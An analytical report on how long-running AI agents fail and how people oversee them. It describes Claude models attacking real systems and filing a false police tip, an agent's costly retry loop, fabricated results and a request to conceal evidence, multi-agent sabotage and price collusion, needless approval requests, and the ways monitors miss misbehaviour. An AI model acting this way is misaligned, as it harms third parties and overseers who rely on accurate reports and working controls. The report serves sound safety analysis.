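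The false police tip had a different cause. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, which had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. It also asked the police to get in touch but left the contact fields empty.

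Claude faced no restriction here, so persistence doesn't explain the false tip. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's view that Claude was apparently just producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That seems plausible, but the effect of a false tip on a police department doesn't depend on intent. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in their records marked as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to investigators, so it had little effect. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and told the police in October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

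Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four earlier ones, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models were also running without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products.

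One explanation is that Claude believed its instructions and mistook real systems for simulated ones. To test this, Anthropic altered the record of a run to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm had become more likely but still carried out the attack, so confusion about the setting can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic also found that the models never strayed from the exercise or tried to conceal their actions, and in some cases tried to stop. This looks more like excessive commitment to the assigned task than pursuit of some other goal.

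Anthropic has shown that training on exploitable environments can make a model attack outside systems in simulation, but not that such training caused the real incidents. The faulty test setup clearly contributed to them.

### Repeating an action that fails

A financial-services company used an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It then tried repeatedly to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000. Because the agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, the loop also disrupted live transactions. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) summarises the case, which is documented in a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant.

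The agent made more than four calls a second, each costing about $3.30. No attacker was involved. Churchill blames the people who set up the agent for not telling it when to stop. The model was only part of the problem, because the harness evidently had no effective limit on calls or spending.

Persistence is often useful, which makes this failure hard to train away. Suppose there is an even chance that a bad record can be repaired, and that each attempt on a repairable record works 30% of the time. After ten failures, the next attempt has about a 0.8% chance of success. At $3.30 a call, another attempt makes sense only if the repair is worth more than $400. After 20 failures the chance is about 0.02%, and the repair would have to be worth nearly $14,000. But if the reward depends only on success, with no penalty for calls, another attempt always has a higher expected reward than giving up.

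In *ASTRA*, tool calls grew out of control when the reward ignored their number. This supports part of this argument, because it shows that a reward can encourage too many calls. It doesn't show that a reward makes a model repeat the same failing call, and there is evidence against that. In Kwa and colleagues' comparison, the later model repeated failed actions much less than the older one, even though developers were using more reinforcement learning by then. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* found that some training methods even discourage useful retries. Nobody has published which model the accounting agent used, so any connection with its training is a guess.

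### False reports and lost goals

An agent that fails a task can still report success. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for GPT-5.6 "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". METR says that in some of the incidents OpenAI shared with it, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

Fabrication differs from GPT-6 Astra's mistake in Epoch AI's test, where the model misread the results of a real experiment. But someone who reads only the final report can't tell the two apart.

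Outcome rewards can favour false reports when the judging model sees only the report. Suppose the judge catches 80% of invented results. If an undetected invention earns 1, while a caught invention and an honest admission of failure both earn 0, then inventing a result earns 0.2 on average, more than admitting failure. A penalty of 1 for each caught invention would lower that average to −0.6, making honesty the better choice. Moonshot's extra check for false claims of having followed an instruction was presumably meant to have this effect.

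The disclaimers in Anthropic's February training run are direct evidence that a model can learn to look honest to its grader, which is close to learning to make false reports but not the same. The published accounts of GPT-5.6 don't trace its fabricated results to any particular reward, so the link between the two is inferred.

An agent can also lose its goal without any deception. In a long run, a summary may leave out a condition from the original instruction, and the agent will then work carefully on the wrong task. FormaTheoria's harness guards against this by keeping the task in every summary. Training may contribute more by offering too little practice than by rewarding the wrong thing. The training attempts in Agent World Model, Mock Worlds and ASTRA were short, so models never had to follow an instruction through hundreds of calls. No study has measured how much this lack of practice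 matters.

### Groups of agents

Running several agents at once adds failures that a single agent couldn't produce. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same server program, each in a different language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others.

Each model tested went through 120 episodes of up to four hours alongside other agents. All the models soon assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised hostile code as another agent's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most either ended with one agent locking out the others or didn't end at all.

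Better models were not consistently more peaceful. The Mythos models often locked out their rivals first and negotiated afterwards. In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to a performance contest between the languages, and the losers gave up the job their user had assigned. The agents had replaced their users' instructions with an agreement of their own, though a contest may be a sensible way to settle a dispute. In other truces, the agents explained the conflict and asked a person to decide.

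Agents with a common goal can also get in each other's way. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Eighty Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code, and 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but most never became part of the game because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared code extensively and still got most of its changes accepted. Putting one agent in charge made little difference, and every group produced a bad game.

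The 1,000 agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem did much better under a lead agent, but they also had a newer model, a list of milestones and a strict grader, whereas no program can decide whether a game is fun. The experiments can't show which of these differences mattered most.

Copies of a model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. When 30 agents started at once on an early version of the game, 18 of them gave their code branches the same name. That was harmless, but the same tendency can overload a shared system. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, more than 20,000 requests per job.

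Agents sometimes coordinate when they are supposed to compete. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents compete to sell goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Each agent was doing its assigned job, so a check on any one agent's results might have found nothing wrong.

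Groups of agents can also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic gave four agents different sets of facts about a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts they had in common pointed to the wrong option, and the facts known to only one agent pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. A main agent that depends on reports from subagents may have the same problem.

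Anthropic ran these experiments on finished models, so the results can't show how much training contributed. Outcome rewards could contribute if a model mostly trains alone and earns rewards only for its own task, but that is an inference. A simpler explanation for the identical choices is that copies of the same model will often produce the same text from the same context.

### How often these failures happen

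Incident reports show that a failure is possible and sometimes how it happened, but they rarely include the runs in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show what share of runs fail that way. The accounting agent's loop might have occurred in one run in a hundred or one in ten million.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is a rare exception. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), with effects on real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be from 11% to 35%.

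But the test called for hacking, and AISI ran the model without the safeguards of a general release. Anthropic's own search for incidents gave a very different figure. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access, or one in 47,000. The two searches used different definitions of an incident and covered different models and tests, and neither figure can be applied to an agent that books flights or repairs software.

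The number of known incidents also depends on how thorough the search is. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and a fourth incident turned up in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million could give a misleadingly low incident rate, because many of those runs may have had no way to reach an outside system.

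Outsiders see only what developers choose or feel obliged to disclose, so a company that searches carefully for incidents and publishes what it finds can look worse than one that does neither. According to Bot Mutiny, Google's Gemini got into the websites of three real companies by guessing during a security test in May 2026, and Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google says the model stopped each time.

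The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do.

A fall in reported incidents would also be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice, but it warns that if later models appear to misbehave much less, they may only have become better at avoiding detection. Even if a company checks 300 runs perfectly and finds no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 incidents in every 10,000 runs.

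## How people oversee long runs

Someone who starts a long run can restrict the agent in advance, check its actions while it works, and review the record after it stops. Restrictions work even when nobody is watching, but the person has to set them before knowing what the agent will run into. A later review can draw on the whole record, but it comes too late to prevent any damage done during the run.

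### Limits set before the run

The agent that made 15,000 paid calls because of one corrupted value could write directly to its company's billing databases. With read-only access, it could still have run up the same bill, but it couldn't have changed the live records. With a $500 spending cap, the harness would have stopped it after about 150 calls, or less than a minute at its pace. But the cap would also cut off a useful job that would have cost $600 to finish.

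Permissions control which tools, files and accounts an agent can use, but they don't prevent harm from the actions they allow. Claude Haiku 4.5 was allowed to fill in web forms, and it used one to send the police a false tip.

People also tend to make permissions too broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allowed any program in Python or another scripting language, which is close to allowing everything because such programs can delete files, send data or run other commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

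A sandbox limits the damage whether or not anyone recognises an action as harmful. But according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sandboxes need upkeep because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

Sandboxes also fail when people set them up wrongly, as in the cybersecurity tests that were accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic has since asked outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, to keep the keys for the model's service outside the sandbox, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look for another route when a task can't be solved.

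Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a model is told it has no access and then reaches the internet anyway, it may conclude that whatever it has reached can't be real. An instruction not to access the internet still applies even if the connection is open.

### Approving actions one at a time

The obvious check during a run is to have a person approve each action. At 20 seconds each, approving 300 calls would take 100 minutes, and the person would have to be available whenever a request appeared. Few people review requests that carefully. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, which is not alarming by itself because most requests are probably harmless. But Anthropic also reports that people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them.

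Anthropic tested how often people block dangerous commands. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding project without knowing what was being measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

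The testers blocked only six commands that the automatic reviewer would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own company's data might do better. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. Still, the testers paid less attention as a session went on, which is a serious problem for long runs, where a person would see far more than 50 requests.

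Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must be about preferences instead of safety, but people do at least stop to consider a plan. Approving a plan also takes one decision instead of hundreds, but that approval can't cover an obstacle that the agent first meets at its 190th call.

### Automatic review before an action runs

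In Anthropic's auto mode, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without review, as do edits inside the project folder. A language model decides whether to allow most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, before they run. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that errs on the side of blocking. If that judgment is to block, the model reasons through the case before making a final decision.

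The second look greatly reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's tests, the quick judgment alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Using both stages cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

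In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the reviewer may treat that as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, even though the request doesn't clearly authorise it.

Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a long run. For example, a reviewer that wrongly flags 0.5% of 3,000 calls interrupts the run 15 times. Auto mode reduces the disruption by returning each refusal to the agent, which can look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, it hands the decision back to a person. If nobody is available, as when Claude Code runs from a script, the process ends. At the measured rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would reach the limit of 20 after about 5,000 calls, so an unattended run could be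 shut down after days even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

Auto mode has stopped some serious mistakes inside Anthropic. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another case, it failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public site.

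Evidence from ordinary use points the same way but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

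A reviewer of this kind looks for dangerous actions, so it can't catch an error made using only safe ones. For example, when GPT-6 Astra mistook missing answers for a research finding in Epoch AI's test, there was no dangerous command for such a reviewer to block.

### Stopping a run

A reviewer can also end the whole run. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic added a classifier to its evaluations that checks for attempts to escape the sandbox and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar classifier now covers many training environments. Anthropic modified this version because simply losing reward whenever it was caught could teach the model to evade the classifier.

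OpenAI's new system allows more time. It alerts safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pauses the run if they can't resolve the alert in that window, according to Fortune (2026). That may be soon enough for an agent slowly drifting from its task, but the accounting agent made about half its calls and spent about $25,000 in 30 minutes. A delayed pause therefore works best alongside hard limits on speed and spending.

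### How people supervise agents in practice

Most people don't leave agents alone for long. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the length of turns in Claude Code, measured from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, ending in early January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it, along with better models. These figures cover interactive sessions, so they don't show how often people start a script and leave it running overnight.

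As people gain experience, they approve less and interrupt more.

| Behaviour | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but as Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

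Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls made through its public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none.

Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but a long run has many chances to include one. If irreversible calls were spread randomly, a run of 300 calls would have a 91% chance of containing at least one. In reality they cluster, since a coding agent may make none while a customer-service agent may send an email every few minutes.

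These data come from a period when Claude Code asked for approval by default. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. A new user who keeps the default settings now delegates most approvals to a model, so the February figures probably understate how common automatic approval is today.

### Agents that stop too soon or ask too often

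An agent can hand control back to a person on its own. In Anthropic's February data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About a third of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. These questions can prevent mistakes, but a needless one at the start of the night may leave an unattended agent idle until morning.

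Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, notes that on long tasks the model sometimes ends its turn early with a list of what remains, an offer to continue, or a report of an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. This happens more at low and medium settings of effort, which controls how much the model thinks. Anthropic recommends high effort for long unattended runs. If the model still stops early, developers can add an instruction to keep going until the work is finished.

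A general instruction to persist could cause trouble, because persistence was behind many of Anthropic's incidents on real websites. A developer wants the agent to keep going after a timeout but not to get around a paywall, and the instruction doesn't distinguish between them. It is safer to specify which obstacles the agent may work around and to use permissions to stop it from getting around the rest.

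The guide also warns that caution can build up until agents ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work. Its remedies include removing lines from system prompts and from the notes and rules that agents carry between sessions. For example, a user might tell an agent to ask before deleting one particular file. If the agent records this as a rule about all deletions, later sessions may stop to ask about every temporary file. Unnecessary requests waste time and wear down the attention people need for the important ones.

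### Reviewing the record afterwards

After a run, people can test the result, read it, or examine the log. Tests are quick and repeatable but cover only what the people who wrote them thought to check. Reading the result catches a wider range of mistakes if the reader knows the subject. Anthropic says in its April 2026 alignment risk update that its staff often used Claude Mythos Preview for tasks lasting hours or days and had learned to expect insecure code and exaggerated research results. But a careful reader of the final report may miss a forbidden shortcut or a deleted file that the report doesn't mention.

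The log can reveal failures, but a run of thousands of calls is too long for most people to read, so developers have models read it first. The AI safety company Apollo Research often needs to grade thousands of trajectories, and scores each from 1 to 10 for how severe a particular failure is, such as exposing a password. In tests on 1,094 trajectories, the scores were less accurate without the rubric that defined severity. Apollo notes that this is unsurprising because the same rubric had determined the correct scores.

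Anthropic has described its own monitoring in unusual detail. One monitor reads only what the model writes, including its chain of thought. Another also reads the input, which normally contains the record of the run so far. The table shows how much of the company's internal traffic each monitor covers.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Common agent harnesses, with extended thinking | Output | All |
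| Other tool use, with extended thinking | Output | 5% |
| Common agent harnesses, calls that take actions | Input and output | 25% |
| Other tool use through the programming interface | Input and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Input and output | 0.02% |

A monitor that samples 25% of an agent's calls can see more than 25% of what the agent does, because the input to a later call also shows the agent's earlier actions. Suppose an agent does something harmful and then makes ten more calls. A monitor that samples 25% of calls has a 94% chance of reading at least one of those ten, while one that samples 0.2% has a 2% chance. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's later report, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

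In April, the output monitor flagged 1.2% of internal traffic and the fuller monitor flagged 1%. A second stage discarded 95% of the fuller monitor's flags. At those rates, 100,000 exchanges would produce 1,000 flags from the fuller monitor, and 50 would remain after the second stage. Researchers read about 50 trajectories a week in total, so models do most of the filtering.

That filtering misses some real problems. When Anthropic planted five transcripts of misbehaviour in a day's traffic, the second stage dropped one. It also dropped two real cases in which Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage had flagged both, but the second focused on more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

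Long transcripts can make bad behaviour harder to detect. On one difficult set of 20 transcripts, the fuller monitor detected 87% of the bad behaviour. With 200,000 tokens of harmless text added before each transcript, it detected 63%, and with another 200,000 added afterwards, 32%. Anthropic considers the last test less realistic, because the monitor normally reads a long run many times as it progresses. On Anthropic's own set of test cases, the monitor detected 87% with either 200,000 or 400,000 added tokens, so added length doesn't always reduce detection this much.

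The biggest weakness of this monitoring was its coverage, which Anthropic said in April did not include reinforcement learning or most evaluations. The unauthorised access to outside systems later turned out to have happened during evaluations. The office of US Representative Casar noted in a letter to Anthropic that one incident from April went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic later reported that another incident, from January, came to light only in August. The company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

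A monitor can't review a run that nobody logged. The August commentary describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and old instructions made it start subagents with their permission checks turned off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the incident from the deletion itself. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm that.

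### What written reasoning adds

A log of tool calls shows what an agent did but often not why. If the accounting agent changes the expected total in a test, the log shows the same edit whether the agent thought the old total was wrong or found this the easiest way to make the tests pass. Its chain of thought might give the reason. Written reasoning can also show that an agent considered a harmful action and decided against it, which the log would not show.

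In 2025, researchers from several AI companies and research institutes argued that developers should try to preserve readable reasoning. On a hard task, a model often has to write down intermediate steps to use later, so people can read at least some of the thinking behind its actions. The researchers warned that this advantage was fragile, because changes in how developers train or build models could remove it.

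One danger is rewarding or punishing a model's reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may keep cheating but stop writing down the plan. Anthropic tries to avoid training on chains of thought for this reason, but found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs. It traced the problem to several configuration errors and added safeguards when it rebuilt its training environments in April 2026.

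The main objection is that a model's written reasons may not be the real causes of its behaviour. The cybersecurity incidents illustrate both sides of the argument. The letter from Casar's office quotes Anthropic's account of a run in which Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The tool calls alone would have shown that the model published the package, but not that it had recognised the danger. Yet its stated belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain its behaviour, since it also attacked when Anthropic made the systems look more clearly real.

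A plan to break a rule in a model's written reasoning is a good reason to investigate, but a harmless explanation there is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Recent tests suggest that reading an agent's reasoning helps monitors somewhat. In Anthropic's April results, agents tried to complete a hidden side task while doing their assigned work. The fuller monitor flagged 94% of attempts by agents without extended thinking and 97% by agents with it. An earlier version flagged 89% and 94%, respectively. Thinking may also have changed what the agents did, so reading their reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

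Another test used only chains of thought from attempts chosen for their stealth. The output monitor flagged 96% of them, and 97% after researchers removed direct discussion of the hidden goal, so it was not relying on that discussion. On a separate set of artificial chains of thought, it flagged only 72%, partly because it missed some in which the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes similar experiments, in which detection depended on the relative strength of the agent and the monitoring model. Researchers give the agent its hidden task in tests like these, so the results may not apply to a model that conceals something of its own accord.

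By contrast, Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from auto mode's reviewer, because an agent could persuade the reviewer to approve a bad call, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer was worse at catching agents that went beyond their instructions. This is consistent with the monitoring results, because the agent's account can confuse a reviewer deciding whether the user authorised an action and still give a monitor evidence of hidden aims. Using both methods covers cases that one alone would miss, such as a dangerous call with an innocent explanation or a harmless-looking call with a suspicious purpose.

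When a model writes little reasoning, reviewers have less evidence of why it acted. If Kimi K2, which has no thinking mode, goes straight from one result to the next call, a reviewer has to infer the model's purpose from its commands. K2 Thinking leaves more evidence, but over 300 calls it may produce far more text than a person could read.

Customers may see less of the model's reasoning than the developer does. The August commentary reports that Anthropic has shown summaries of Claude's thinking by default since Claude Opus 4, to make it harder for competitors to train on the original text. With Claude Fable 5, the company also began paraphrasing much of what the model writes between tool calls. A customer's log can therefore contain every command an agent ran but only a shortened version of its reasons.
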